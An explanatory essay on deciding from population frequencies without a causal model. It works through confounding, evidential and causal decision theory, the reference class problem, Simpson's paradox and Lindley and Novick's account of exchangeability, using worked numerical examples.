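# Choosing actions from population frequencies without a causal model

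## The decision problem and the simplest rule for it

Choosing from population frequencies means deciding what to do based on how often an outcome followed an act among other people, without knowing why it followed. Patients do this when they use recovery rates to choose a treatment, and school leavers do it when they choose a course by what its graduates earn. The problem belongs partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and partly to the philosophy of probability and statistics. The difficulty is that people who did the act may have already differed from people who did not, and the gap in their outcomes may come entirely from that earlier difference.

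Call the person who has to choose the agent. She has several possible acts, each act a can lead to various outcomes o, and a number u(o), the utility of o, measures how much she wants each outcome. Her data come from a reference class R, a group of cases that share certain features, such as adults who spent a given Sunday on a given beach. The conditional frequency freq(o | a, R) is the share of cases with outcome o among those members of R who did a. What she lacks is a causal model, an account of which factors influence which. The simplest rule she could follow is this:

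choose the act a that maximises Σₒ u(o) × freq(o | a, R)

For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by the share of people who got that outcome after doing the act, and adds up the products. She then takes the act with the largest total. The rule involves what philosophers call a direct inference, since the agent takes a frequency in R as the probability for one member of R, herself.

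The probabilities should vary with the act because the act can affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives numbers for a similar case. Its student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing after studying is worth 1 to her and failing after studying −8, while passing without studying is worth 5 and failing without studying −2. The expected value of studying is then 0.1, and that of not studying is −0.6. If she had taken her 90% and 20% from last year's pass rates among students who did and did not study, she would have been following the simplest rule. It would probably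 have served her well, but it could have misled her, because students who study may also be abler to begin with.

### The sunscreen example

Suppose that 10% of the people on a beach burn easily. Of these, 90% wear sunscreen, compared with 10% of the others. Sunscreen protects both groups. Among people who burn easily, 30% of those with sunscreen and 60% of those without it get burned. Among the others, the rates are 2% and 10%. These burn rates are invented for illustration. For 10,000 people, the counts are as follows.

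| | With sunscreen | Of these, burned | Without sunscreen | Of these, burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn easily (1,000) | 900 | 270 | 100 | 60 |
| Others (9,000) | 900 | 18 | 8,100 | 810 |
| Everyone (10,000) | 1,800 | 288 (16%) | 8,200 | 870 (10.6%) |

The agent does not know her skin type and has seen only the bottom row. She cares only about avoiding a burn, so no burn is worth 1 and a burn is worth 0. Wearing sunscreen then scores 0.84 and going without scores 0.894, so under the simplest rule she goes without. Yet the comparison reverses when the two skin types are considered separately, because sunscreen halves the risk for people who burn easily and cuts it to a fifth for everyone else, and she must belong to one of those groups.

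Skin type is a confounder, a factor that influences both who does the act and what outcome follows. Half of the wearers burn easily, compared with one in 82 of the non-wearers. If the 1,800 wearers had gone without sunscreen, 35% of them would have burned, which is 24.4 percentage points above the non-wearers' rate because of the difference in skin type. Sunscreen lowered the wearers' rate by 19 points, to 16%, which left the crude gap of 5.4 points.

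The causal effect of an act is the difference in outcome that would result from setting the act one way rather than another. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) distinguishes E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who in fact do a, from E(U(a)), the average utility that would result if everyone did a. His running example is a genetic lesion that disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, but the notation also applies to the beach case.

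Where the assumptions allow it, adjustment is one way to get from the first quantity to the second. This means comparing the acts within each group, then averaging the results over the groups with weights that do not depend on the act chosen. The natural weights here are the shares of the two skin types among everyone on the beach.

With sunscreen: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

Without sunscreen: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

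The crude and adjusted rates average the same four burn rates with different weights. The crude rates weight people who burn easily and the rest at 50% and 50% for wearers, and at roughly 1% and 99% for non-wearers. After adjustment, sunscreen lowers the risk by 30 points for people who burn easily and 8 points for the rest, an average of 10.2 points.

We need a standard of success to call the crude verdict a mistake, and Sjölander complains that decision theorists often rank their theories without stating one. He proposes judging a theory by how a population would fare, on average, if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it. In the beach example, 11.6% of people currently burn. If everyone followed the simplest rule, nobody would wear sunscreen and 15% would burn, compared with 4.8% if everyone followed the adjusted comparison.

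Collecting more data of the same kind would not fix the rule, since the 16% and the 10.6% are already exact. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) notes more generally that even infinite data often do not determine the causal effect when some confounders are unobserved.

Confounding does not always lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that only half of the people who burn easily wear sunscreen, with everything else unchanged. Now 12% of wearers burn and 12.9% of non-wearers, so an agent who follows the simplest rule wears sunscreen, though she greatly underestimates how much it helps. Once the share of easy burners who wear sunscreen passes about 55%, she goes without it. It seems strange that her choice should depend on other people's habits when the sunscreen and the skin are the same in each case.

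### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act for which the expected value of the outcome, conditional on performing that act, is highest. Ahmed defends it in *Evidential Decision Theory* and summarizes it as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." In what the textbook chapter calls the state-free form, the value of an act a is Σₒ u(o) × Cr(o | a), where Cr(o | a) is the agent's credence, or degree of confidence, in outcome o given that she does a. An act's value depends on which outcomes it indicates, whether it causes them or is merely a symptom of them. The formula includes no causal terms, which the theory's defenders count as a merit because probability is much better understood than causation.

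Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, argues that the noncausal theory commends an irrational policy of "managing the news", or arranging to get good news about matters over which one has no control. He concedes that the noncausal theory will do when the causal relations are right for it, and that they very often are. Of the several formulas for the causal theory, Brian Skyrms's is the closest match to the beach example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it, the agent first works out the act's expected utility under each full description K of the factors she cannot influence.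 She then averages these utilities, weighting each by the plain probability P(K), which does not vary with the act. With skin type as K and the population shares as P(K), the results are 4.8% and 15%. Skyrms's formula is adjustment, with the agent's own probabilities as the weights. The calculation is this simple because skin type is by stipulation the only other thing that matters in the example. In a real case, K would have to cover everything relevant that the agent cannot influence.

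Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is a case where the two theories recommend different choices. A transparent box holds £1,000. A black box holds £1,000,000 if a demon has predicted that the agent will take only the black box, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. In the textbook chapter's version, the demon has made this offer to many people and has almost always predicted correctly. If the agent is 95% confident that the demon has predicted her choice, whichever choice she makes, the evidential value of taking only the black box is £950,000 and that of taking both is £51,000. The causal theorist answers that the money is already in the black box or not, and that taking both boxes yields £1,000 more in either case.

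The popular argument for taking one box is that people who did so nearly always left rich, so it is better to be one of them. This is an informal version of the simplest rule. The chapter responds with a comparison it credits to Adam Bales. There are two buttons, "dark" and "blonde", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" collects a million, but a dark-haired person cannot win a million with either button. Hair colour plays the same role here as skin type in the beach example. Whether Newcomb's problem is really like this is still disputed, even among critics of the evidential theory. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis's charge was right but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it.

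The simplest rule has the same form as evidential decision theory, but replaces Cr(o | a) with freq(o | a, R). This assumes that the agent's confidence that she will burn, given that she wears sunscreen, equals the share of wearers who burned. Evidential decision theory makes no such assumption, so it does not by itself lead to the sunburn. Ahmed writes that confidence in an event may depend on how often similar events happen, but need not. His example is a racehorse that has never run the race in question and whose past races took place in all sorts of conditions against all sorts of opposition.

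What the premise amounts to becomes visible if the agent splits her credence by skin type s:

Cr(burn | a) = Σₛ Cr(burn | a, s) × Cr(s | a)

Suppose she accepts the four burn rates in the table. If wearing sunscreen would raise her confidence that she burns easily from 10% to 50%, and going without would lower it to about 1%, she gets the crude figures and goes without. If her choice would tell her nothing about her skin, Cr(s | a) stays at 10% and 90% whatever she does. She then puts her risk of burning at 4.8% with sunscreen and 15% without, so she wears it. This reasoning is orthodox evidential decision theory and does not mention causes. An agent who has only the bottom row of the table cannot do this calculation, though she can still doubt that the row describes her.

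Sjölander reads the theory more narrowly. He defines the expectations of both evidential and causal agents as models of population averages, so an evidential agent with a correct model goes by the crude rates. He then proves that, by his measure, causal agents do at least as well as evidential ones, provided that each has a correct model of the average her theory uses and that the theory affects people's utility only through their acts. He suspects that some authors have meant the individual's own prospects all along, but reports finding no clear statement of this. Ahmed's remarks on confidence come close to one. The proof does not apply to an evidential theory based on the individual's own prospects, but it does count against the simplest rule.

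### Three answers

On one view, an agent can solve the problem by deriving the causal effect of each act from observed frequencies and explicitly stated causal assumptions, then choosing by that effect. In the beach example, the assumptions would include that skin type is the only confounder, and someone would need to have recorded skin type.

Others think that once the agent picks the reference class that matches everything she knows about herself and her choice, the conditional frequencies in that class already favour the right act, so she doesn't need to ask anything further about causes. Her class might be people of unknown skin type who decided by reading a table, and there may be no records of such people.

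Another possibility is that the answer depends on the situation, and conditional frequencies can guide an agent only if the way she comes to act is related in the right way to how the people in the data came to act. A regular who packs sunscreen out of habit can fairly put her risk at 16%, but a hotel guest who gets a bottle because a coin landed heads should expect a risk of 4.8%.

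## Which group's frequencies apply to a single case

The regular and the hotel guest both belong to the class of people on the beach. Each also belongs to many smaller classes, such as people who pack sunscreen out of habit, and to larger ones, such as everyone who sunbathed that summer. The share who burn differs from class to class, so anyone using a frequency as one person's probability of burning has to decide which class to take it from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

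John Venn, an English logician, described this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He pointed out that any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In his made-up example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption, the old name for tuberculosis. John Smith, who is English and has consumption, must decide whether to go. Both figures could be true whether Madeira harmed all English consumptives or benefited all of them, provided that they make up no more than a tenth of each class.

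Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects the rival interpretations of probability as well as frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which an event occurs, so it depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it is the support that some evidence gives to a hypothesis, so it varies with the evidence. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, and John Smith's trip belongs to many such kinds. Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of confidence, and they face the problem if they require people's confidence to match known frequencies or chances. They can avoid it by requiring only consistency, but then John Smith may have any degree of confidence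 that Madeira will cure him. Hájek thinks the versions of these interpretations that escape the problem typically leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event could be, given that it seems to change with each way of classifying the event. Hájek answers that probability always relates an event to a condition. There is a probability that John Smith benefits given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but there is no unconditional probability that he benefits. Textbooks define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B), which presupposes that B and "A and B" have probabilities of their own, whereas Hájek takes conditional probability as basic. The epistemological problem is which of the many conditional probabilities John Smith should rely on, and Hájek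 concedes that this problem remains.

The simplest rule uses conditional frequencies, freq(o | a, R), so it is already compatible with Hájek's answer to the metaphysical problem. But the formula doesn't specify which group to use as R.

### Rules for direct inference

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) traces most theories of direct inference back to Hans Reichenbach. His rule was to use the narrowest class for which one can compile suitable statistics. In the paper's example, a doctor knows that Eric has jaundice and that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, so she should be 80% confident that Eric has hepatitis. If Eric also has a fever and she then finds good statistics for jaundiced patients with a fever, she should use those instead.

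Reichenbach's rule is weak because it doesn't specify how much evidence a class needs before its statistics are "suitable". The narrowest class contains only Eric. Its frequency of hepatitis is either 0% or 100%, and the doctor would have to diagnose him to know which, so she has to use a broader class.

Henry Kyburg spent decades trying to make the choice of reference class more exact. In *The Reference Class* (1983), he admitted that under his earlier system it had been hard to be sure when one had found the right class. In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, a paper from the late 1980s that went online much later, Kyburg (2013) asks how far an agent can get with the statistics she has, and gives three principles for setting aside a frequency that conflicts with another.

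The subset principle is a more careful version of Reichenbach's rule. Suppose a ball is in an urn where 80% of the balls are black, and the urn is in a room where 50% of the balls are black. The balls in the urn are a subset of the balls in the room, so the agent uses the 80% and ignores the 50%.

Kyburg's "Bayesian principle" covers cases where the agent knows how someone selected the ball. The room now holds 100 balls, 50 of them black, in ten urns. Nine of the urns each hold four black balls and one white ball. The tenth holds the remaining 55, of which 14 are black. An agent who knows only that the ball is somewhere in the room should put the probability of black at 50%. If she knows that someone picked an urn at random and then drew a ball from it at random, the figure becomes:

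0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 25.5% = 74.5%

The balls are the same in both cases, and only the agent's information about the selection has changed. Similarly, the regular and the hotel guest differ in how each came to have sunscreen on.

The supersample principle applies when the agent estimates a frequency from a sample. If she has observed 500 people, she may not base her estimate on only 100 of them.

The three principles do not resolve every conflict. Kyburg imagines a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists. Neither group contains the other, and the share of pacifists among Republican Quakers could be anything from 0% to 100%. Kyburg thinks that neither figure applies, and that it is not entirely unreasonable for conflicting information to leave us in ignorance. John Smith is in the same position. *A Modification to Evidential Probability*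 (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg, 2013) discusses an agent with conflicting statistics about red berries and about soft berries. If the agent knew that all the red berries in its records were also soft, the subset principle would let it disregard the figures for soft berries in general. Without that knowledge, the principle does not help. The paper proposes a scheme that gives more definite answers in such cases, though Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg admit that it loses some intuitive appeal.

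Bacchus and his colleagues replace the search for a single class with a count of possibilities. Their agent considers every way the world could be that fits what she knows, and treats them all as equally likely. Her confidence in a statement is the share of these possibilities in which it is true. The preference for more specific classes follows from the counting, so it needs no separate rule. However, the list of possibilities depends on the vocabulary she uses to describe the world, a problem close to the one Hájek finds in the classical interpretation.

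### Twelve cases and twelve thousand

The narrowest class is often small, and small classes give imprecise estimates. Suppose a patient is considering a drug that 12,000 people have taken, 3,600 of whom (30%) had nausea. She has a rare kidney condition. Twelve of the 12,000 also had it, and seven of those 12 had nausea. She is willing to take the drug if her risk of nausea is below 40%.

The 58% rate describes the 12 cases exactly, but she is not one of them. She needs the rate among people with her condition in general, which 12 cases leave very uncertain. A standard 95% interval, from a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, runs from 28% to 85%. For everyone who takes the drug, the interval is 29% to 31%. The narrow class matches her better but gives a far less precise figure.

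Under Kyburg's rule, two intervals conflict only if neither lies inside the other. When one does lie inside the other, the agent uses the tighter interval, whichever class it comes from, unless some third piece of information rules it out. The range from 29% to 31% lies inside the range from 28% to 85%, so the patient uses the tighter range and takes the drug. Suppose instead that eight of the 12 had nausea, with the total still at 3,600. The interval for her condition becomes 35% to 90%, which no longer contains the other one. The two intervals then conflict, so the subset principle applies and she has to use the narrow class. She gets no verdict, because 40% falls inside its interval.

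So one more case of nausea widens her interval from two points to 55. It is hard to believe that seven cases out of 12 should make no difference to her and that eight should replace everything she knew before, even though it is reasonable to trust a precise figure until something contradicts it. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (2017) argues that the solution of Kyburg and his later co-author Teng and a more recent one by Paul Thorn both give unreasonable probabilities. It recommends a Bayesian analysis of the data from the narrowest class.

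A simple Bayesian compromise combines the general rate of 30% with the rate among people who have the patient's condition. She treats the general rate as if it came from additional people with her condition, and adds them to the 12 real ones, seven of whom had nausea. If she counts the general rate as 20 people, six of whom had nausea, her estimate is (6 + 7)/(20 + 12), or 41%.

| Nausea among the 12 | 95% interval for her condition | Range under Kyburg's rule | General rate counted as 20 people | General rate counted as 100 people |
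|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28–85% | 29–31% | 41% | 33% |
| 8 | 35–90% | 35–90% | 44% | 34% |

The extra case now moves her estimate by one to three points. But her choice depends on how much weight she gives the general rate. She refuses the drug if she treats that rate as evidence from 20 people, and takes it if she treats the rate as evidence from 100. The weight reflects how closely she thinks people with her condition resemble others who take the drug, and 12 cases are too few to determine that.

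A hospital that has to predict nausea for thousands of patients with many different conditions has an easier task, because it can try various weights and keep the one that predicts best overall. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, and that purely statistical tools can then keep it small but cannot solve it for one individual.

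### Acting on what one knows

*Probability as a Guide to Life* (Beebee and Papineau 1997) argues that an agent has things backwards if she worries that even the best available frequency is only a stand-in for her real probability, which would depend on facts about her that nobody has recorded. The paper addresses a slightly different question from Reichenbach and Kyburg, who were concerned with what to believe on given evidence. It asks which degree of belief an agent should act on, given what she wants.

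1. Consistency does not make a choice a good one. Betty is 90% confident that ordinary coins land heads, so she stakes large sums against small ones on heads. Her bets fit her beliefs, but they are bad bets.
2. The right degree of belief cannot always be 1 for what will happen and 0 for what will not, because the outcome may not yet be fixed when the agent has to choose.
3. Nor does it always equal the single-case chance, which is the probability given all the laws and all the facts of the situation at that moment. Suppose that Alma tosses a fair coin, covers it with her hand, and puts up £2 against the agent's £1 that it is not heads. The chance of heads is already either 0 or 1, but the agent should act on 0.5, and so accept.
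4. A bet based on a probability relative to what the agent knows is as good as one based on an equal single-case chance.
5. Knowing the single-case chance is still better than not knowing it, but the value of acting on relative probabilities already explains why.

They conclude that an agent should act on the probability of the outcome relative to what the agent knows about the set-up. They call this the relative principle.

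The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Beebee and Papineau defend with an example about two devices. A machine makes either device A or device B, each with probability 0.5. Device A prints "heads" with a chance of 0.8 and device B with a chance of 0.2. The agent has a device from this machine but does not know which kind it is, so her probability for heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Alma offers her the same bet as before, with £3 to win on a £1 stake. Her expected return is £1.50, so she accepts. If the device is in fact a B, the expected return is only 60p, and someone who knew that would decline. Dorinda gets the same offer on a device that she knows has a chance of exactly 0.5. Beebee and Papineau see no reason to prefer Dorinda's bet, since both women are paying £1 for an expected £1.50.

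Beebee and Papineau reject the reply that 0.5 is merely the agent's best estimate of the chance. It would be a strange estimate, since she knows that the chance is either 0.8 or 0.2. It is an average of the two, weighted by probabilities that are themselves relative to what she knows. They also consider an agent who has seen her device print "heads" twice. The probability that it is an A is now 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 16/17, and her probability for heads next time is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17. This is the right figure for her to bet on, even though no device has ever had a 13/17 chance of printing heads.

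For the fifth premise, they use a result they credit to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good. A ball is in one of three boxes, each with probability 1/3, and Felicity offers to bet £3 against the agent's £2 that it is not in box 1. If the agent has to decide at once, the bet is worth 1/3 × £5, or £1.67, which is less than the agent's £2 stake, so she declines and gains nothing. If she may look in box 3 first, then a third of the time she finds the ball there and declines. Otherwise the bet is worth £2.50 and she accepts, for an expected gain of 50p. Looking first is therefore worth 33p on average. This gives the agent a practical reason to prefer narrower classes when the information is free and she knows the probabilities for those classes. Looking doesn't always give a better result, because if the ball is in box 2, it leads her to accept a bet that she will lose.

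The relative principle has gaps that matter for the patient with the kidney condition. She doesn't know the relevant probabilities, and Beebee and Papineau set aside the question of what agents should do in that situation. They also accept that some descriptions have no probability. If an agent knows only that a coin came from a black box that makes coins, they think no degree of belief in heads is correct, because such boxes vary too much for any general law to hold.

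Beebee and Papineau concentrate on cases like Alma's bet, where accepting or declining has no influence on what the device prints. They say they do this to bypass the debate between causal and evidential decision theory, and that their points apply equally to both. That seems fair for the devices, where there is one probability of heads and both theories use it the same way. But they also mention giving up smoking and taking medicine as everyday choices that fit the principle, and people do those things to change the outcome. The agent on the beach needs one probability of burning if she wears sunscreen and another if she does not. The relative principle does not specify whether these are probabilities given the news that she wears it or probabilities of what would follow if she did.

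### Chances that depend on the act

Richard Bradley considers choices of this kind in *Chance as a Guide to Life*. The familiar idea, which David Lewis made famous as the Principal Principle, is that people should match their confidence in a statement to its chance of being true. Bradley argues that a principle about choice is more fundamental, and calls it Choice from Chance. Suppose that two acts can each lead only to a good outcome G or a bad outcome B, and that the agent knows the chances of G and B conditional on each act. She should then choose act A over act A* exactly when

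ch(G | A) > ch(G | A*)

If the chance of more than 5 mm of rain next month is above one half, for example, an agent should bet on it rather than against it at the same stakes. Bradley derives a version of Lewis's principle from this principle, given some modest assumptions about preference, and argues that the derivation does not work in reverse. He also derives stochastic dominance, a rule for acts with more than two possible outcomes. Under this rule, an agent chooses an act if, for every possible outcome, it gives her a higher chance of getting something at least as good as that outcome.

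Bradley's vaccination example shows how demanding stochastic dominance is. An epidemic will infect 80% of a population and kill 10% of those it infects. A vaccine prevents infection but carries a 15% risk of side effects that are worse than having the disease and surviving it. Dominance does not favour the vaccine on these figures, although Bradley claims it does, because 92% of unvaccinated people end up no worse off than if they had the disease and survived, compared with 85% of vaccinated people. The vaccine may well be the better choice, because it removes an 8% risk of death, but the agent has to judge how much worse death is than the side effects.

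Bradley means Choice from Chance to be acceptable to both sides in the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. He assumes only that agents should compare the expected utility of each act on the supposition that they perform it, and each side can interpret "supposition" in its own way. His assumptions about chance still help with the sunscreen case. Like Lewis, he holds that the chances at a given time already reflect everything that has happened by then, including facts such as the agent's skin type. If we treat the four burn rates in the sunscreen table as chances, Choice from Chance favours sunscreen whichever skin type she has. The crude rates of 16% and 10.6% are not the chances of burning for anyone on the beach. If she had taken them for her own conditional chances, the same principle would have favoured going without sunscreen.

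### Frequencies among people who acted

An agent can use the rules for direct inference to decide which frequency applies to a case with certain known features. But to choose between two acts, she needs to compare them, and the difference between two well-chosen frequencies may not be the effect of acting. This difficulty is hard to see in Venn's example because his figures are for people whom Madeira harms or benefits, as if the effect of living there were already known. A register of deaths among English residents of Madeira would be much harder to use, since many of them went there because they were already ill.

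Narrowing the class does not by itself help. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people on the beach are left-handed, and that left-handedness has nothing to do with skin type, sunscreen or burning. An agent who learns that she is left-handed belongs to a narrower class with good statistics, so under Reichenbach's rule she should use that class. Its burn rates are about the same as the crude rates for the whole beach, so she goes without sunscreen, as before. If she instead uses the class of people who burn easily, which also has 1,000 members, she wears sunscreen, because the wearers in that class burned half as often as the others.

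Both classes are equally narrow, but only skin type is a confounder. In either class, the agent can take the frequency as her probability only if she regards herself as interchangeable with its members, a judgement that statisticians call exchangeability. A defender of direct inference can say that the left-handed agent should keep narrowing her class until she has used everything she knows about herself and her choice, but it is disputed whether that would always remove the causal problem.

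## The same table can support opposite choices

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981), Lindley and Novick used judgements of exchangeability to explain why the same figures can favour one choice for a doctor and the opposite choice for a farmer. The paper begins with 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
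|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (40) | 30 | 18 (60%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Women (40) | 10 | 2 (20%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Everyone (80) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |

Treated patients did better than untreated patients by ten points overall, but worse by ten points among both men and women. Lindley and Novick invite readers to multiply every number by 10,000 to rule out a small sample as the explanation.

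### Simpson's reversal

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's reversal or Simpson's paradox, after a paper E. H. Simpson published in 1951. The sunscreen figures also followed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of people known to be infected died in Italy than in China, although within every age group the share was larger in China.

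As on the beach, the two overall rates weight the subgroups differently.

Treated: 75% × 60% + 25% × 20% = 50%

Untreated: 25% × 70% + 75% × 30% = 40%

Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and most of the treated patients were men. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and so hesitated to give it to women, whose recovery rate was much lower. They also prove that the treated can do better overall but worse within each sex only if the sex that makes up a larger share of the treated than of the untreated also recovers more often.

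Complete reversals may be rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, but it adds that researchers can divide real data into groups in many ways.

Suppose a doctor has a new patient whose sex she does not know. Lindley and Novick admit that this is odd, and suggest replacing sex with a genetic trait that is hard to test for. If the doctor goes by the bottom row, she treats the patient. Yet she would stop if she learned the patient's sex, whether the patient was a man or a woman. Lindley and Novick think it clear that she should withhold the treatment.

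### From patients to plants

They then keep every number and change the labels. The 80 patients become 80 plants, the treated patients become a white variety and the untreated a black variety. Recovery becomes a high yield, men become tall plants and women become short ones. Half of the white plants have a high yield, compared with 40% of the black plants, but the black plants do better in both height groups.

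This time the farmer should go by the bottom row and plant the white variety. Height is partly a result of the variety, since 75% of white plants grow tall and only 25% of black plants do. Tall plants yield more, so the white variety's higher yield comes partly from its height. The 70% rate for tall black plants is the best in the table, but the farmer cannot choose a plant's height when she sows, and black seed usually grows into short plants.

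The two cases together give an argument against a whole family of rules:

1. The act, the third feature and the outcome occur together equally often in both cases.
2. The doctor should withhold the treatment from a patient of unknown sex, while the farmer should plant the white variety, which occupies the treatment's place in the table.
3. A rule that takes only these joint frequencies as its input must give the same answer in both cases.
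4. Every such rule therefore gives the wrong answer in at least one of them.

The simplest rule, comparing the overall rates, gives the right choice for the plants but the wrong one for the patient. Always comparing within subgroups does the reverse. More elaborate statistics, including tests of whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, do not help if they use the same input.

Collecting more features may not settle the choice. *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* illustrates this with an invented trial of 285 patients. Overall, 54% of the treated and 44% of the untreated recover. The untreated do better within each sex, by 33% to 27% among men and by 67% to 64% among women. But the same patients can also fall into age groups in which the treated do better, by 57% to 33% among those under 50 and by 53% to 50% among the rest. Adjusting for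 sex favours withholding the drug, while adjusting for age favours giving it. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, mathematically, some way of dividing the population will reverse any association. An analyst could cross-classify the patients by sex and age, but she would still have to decide which features resemble sex and which resemble height. Someone could also relabel the larger table, just as Lindley and Novick relabelled the small one.

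### When better in every case means better overall

Another response is to reject the verdict about the plants because it seems to violate the sure-thing principle, an attractive rule proposed by Leonard Savage. Under this principle, an agent who prefers one act to another if some event is true, and also if it is false, should prefer that act when she does not know whether the event is true. The doctor's choice follows the principle, but the farmer's seems to violate it, since black plants do better both among tall plants and among short ones.

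Lindley and Novick reply that the farmer never has the preferences the principle requires, because by the time a plant is tall, she can no longer choose its variety. Pearl (2011), in *Simpson's Paradox*, taken from his book *Causality* (2000), turns this into a theorem. An action that raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The condition holds for the patients, because the drug does not change their sex, but it fails for the plants, because switching from black seed to white raises the share of tall plants from 25% to 75%.

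The condition also matters outside medicine and farming, as a simplified version of a game in the *Hydra* paper shows. An urn contains 285 balls marked to match the patients in the paper's trial. A player chooses "treated" or "untreated", draws until she gets a ball with that mark, and wins if the ball is also marked "recovered". She should choose "treated", which wins 54% of the time. Now suppose someone first sorts the same balls into a men's urn and a women's urn, and gives her one of the two. She should then choose "untreated", whichever urn she has. The best choice changes because the men's balls mostly lose, and choosing "treated" in the first game makes her much less likely to end up with one. After the balls are sorted, her choice cannot affect whether she gets a man's ball or a woman's.

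### Exchangeability

Lindley and Novick treat probabilities as a person's degrees of confidence. Let Xᵢ record whether patient i recovers. A person regards n patients as exchangeable in X if her joint probability

p(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂, …, Xₙ = xₙ)

stays the same however she permutes the patients. A further patient is exchangeable with them if the same holds for all n + 1.

A doctor can regard patients as exchangeable without regarding them as independent. Suppose she thinks a new drug cures either 30% or 70% of patients, and finds the two rates equally likely. Her probability that a particular one of three patients fails to recover while the other two recover is 0.5 × (0.3² × 0.7 + 0.7² × 0.3), or 10.5%, whichever patient she picks. But because she regards the patients as alike, she can learn about one from the others. If she sees two of them recover, her probability that the third will recover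 rises from 50% to 64%.

When n is large, her probability that the next patient will recover is the share of earlier patients who did. The proof relies on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea of exchangeability. Under this theorem, someone who thinks of probability as personal confidence can use a frequency as her probability, so long as she judges the patients to be exchangeable.

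That judgement is often reasonable only among patients who share some feature. Units are exchangeable in X given Y = y if

p(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ | Y₁ = … = Yₙ = y)

stays the same under every permutation. In an appendix, Lindley and Novick give a stronger definition that also covers units with different values of Y. It is useful for predictions about several new patients at once, but the weaker one is enough for a single patient.

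They can now explain the difference between the doctor and the farmer. The doctor may judge her new patient exchangeable in recovery with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment, so the four rates for men and women carry over. If she doesn't know the patient's sex, she also needs a probability that the patient is a man:

p(recovery | treated) = 60% × p(man | treated) + 20% × p(woman | treated)

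Men made up 75% of the treated patients, but that figure reflects how someone else allocated the treatment, so the decision-maker has no reason to use it for her patient. Lindley and Novick suggest that she might instead judge the patient exchangeable in sex with the whole population, half of whom are men, and regard the patient's sex as independent of her decision.

Treated: 50% × 60% + 50% × 20% = 40%

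Untreated: 50% × 70% + 50% × 30% = 50%

The farmer judges a new white plant exchangeable with earlier white plants in yield and height together. She therefore expects the same share of tall plants as before, along with the same yields, and can use the rates of 50% and 40% directly.

Exchangeability also helps to decide whom a set of data describes. In another of their tables, 20 out of 100 patients have a disease. A test is positive for 16 of these 20 and for 24 of the other 80, so 40% of the patients with a positive result have the disease. That figure applies to a new patient whom the doctor judges exchangeable with the 100 in both disease and test result. If the patient comes from another city, the doctor may think that only the test's rates of positive results carry over, 80% among the sick and 30% among the healthy. She then needs another source for how common the disease is in that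 city. If 5% of people there have it, a positive result means only a 12% chance of disease.

The relevant feature may be one that nobody has measured, as in the case that led to the paper. Two groups of students learned by different methods, and each student took a test beforehand. Lindley and Novick object to comparing students with equal scores on that test, because scores are imprecise and a student from a strong group is likely to have more ability than one with the same score from a weak group. A new student might consider herself exchangeable with others of the same true ability, but the records contain only scores.

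### Why Lindley and Novick avoided causes

Lindley and Novick considered explaining the opposite choices by saying that the treatment does not cause a patient's sex, while the variety does cause a plant's height. They decided against it, mainly because they thought that nobody had defined causation well enough. They find Donald Rubin's definition of a causal effect, which compares two treatments of a single unit, acceptable but incomplete. A unit can usually receive only one of the treatments, so an investigator testing a causal claim has to compare similar units, and whether two units are similar is again a judgement of exchangeability.

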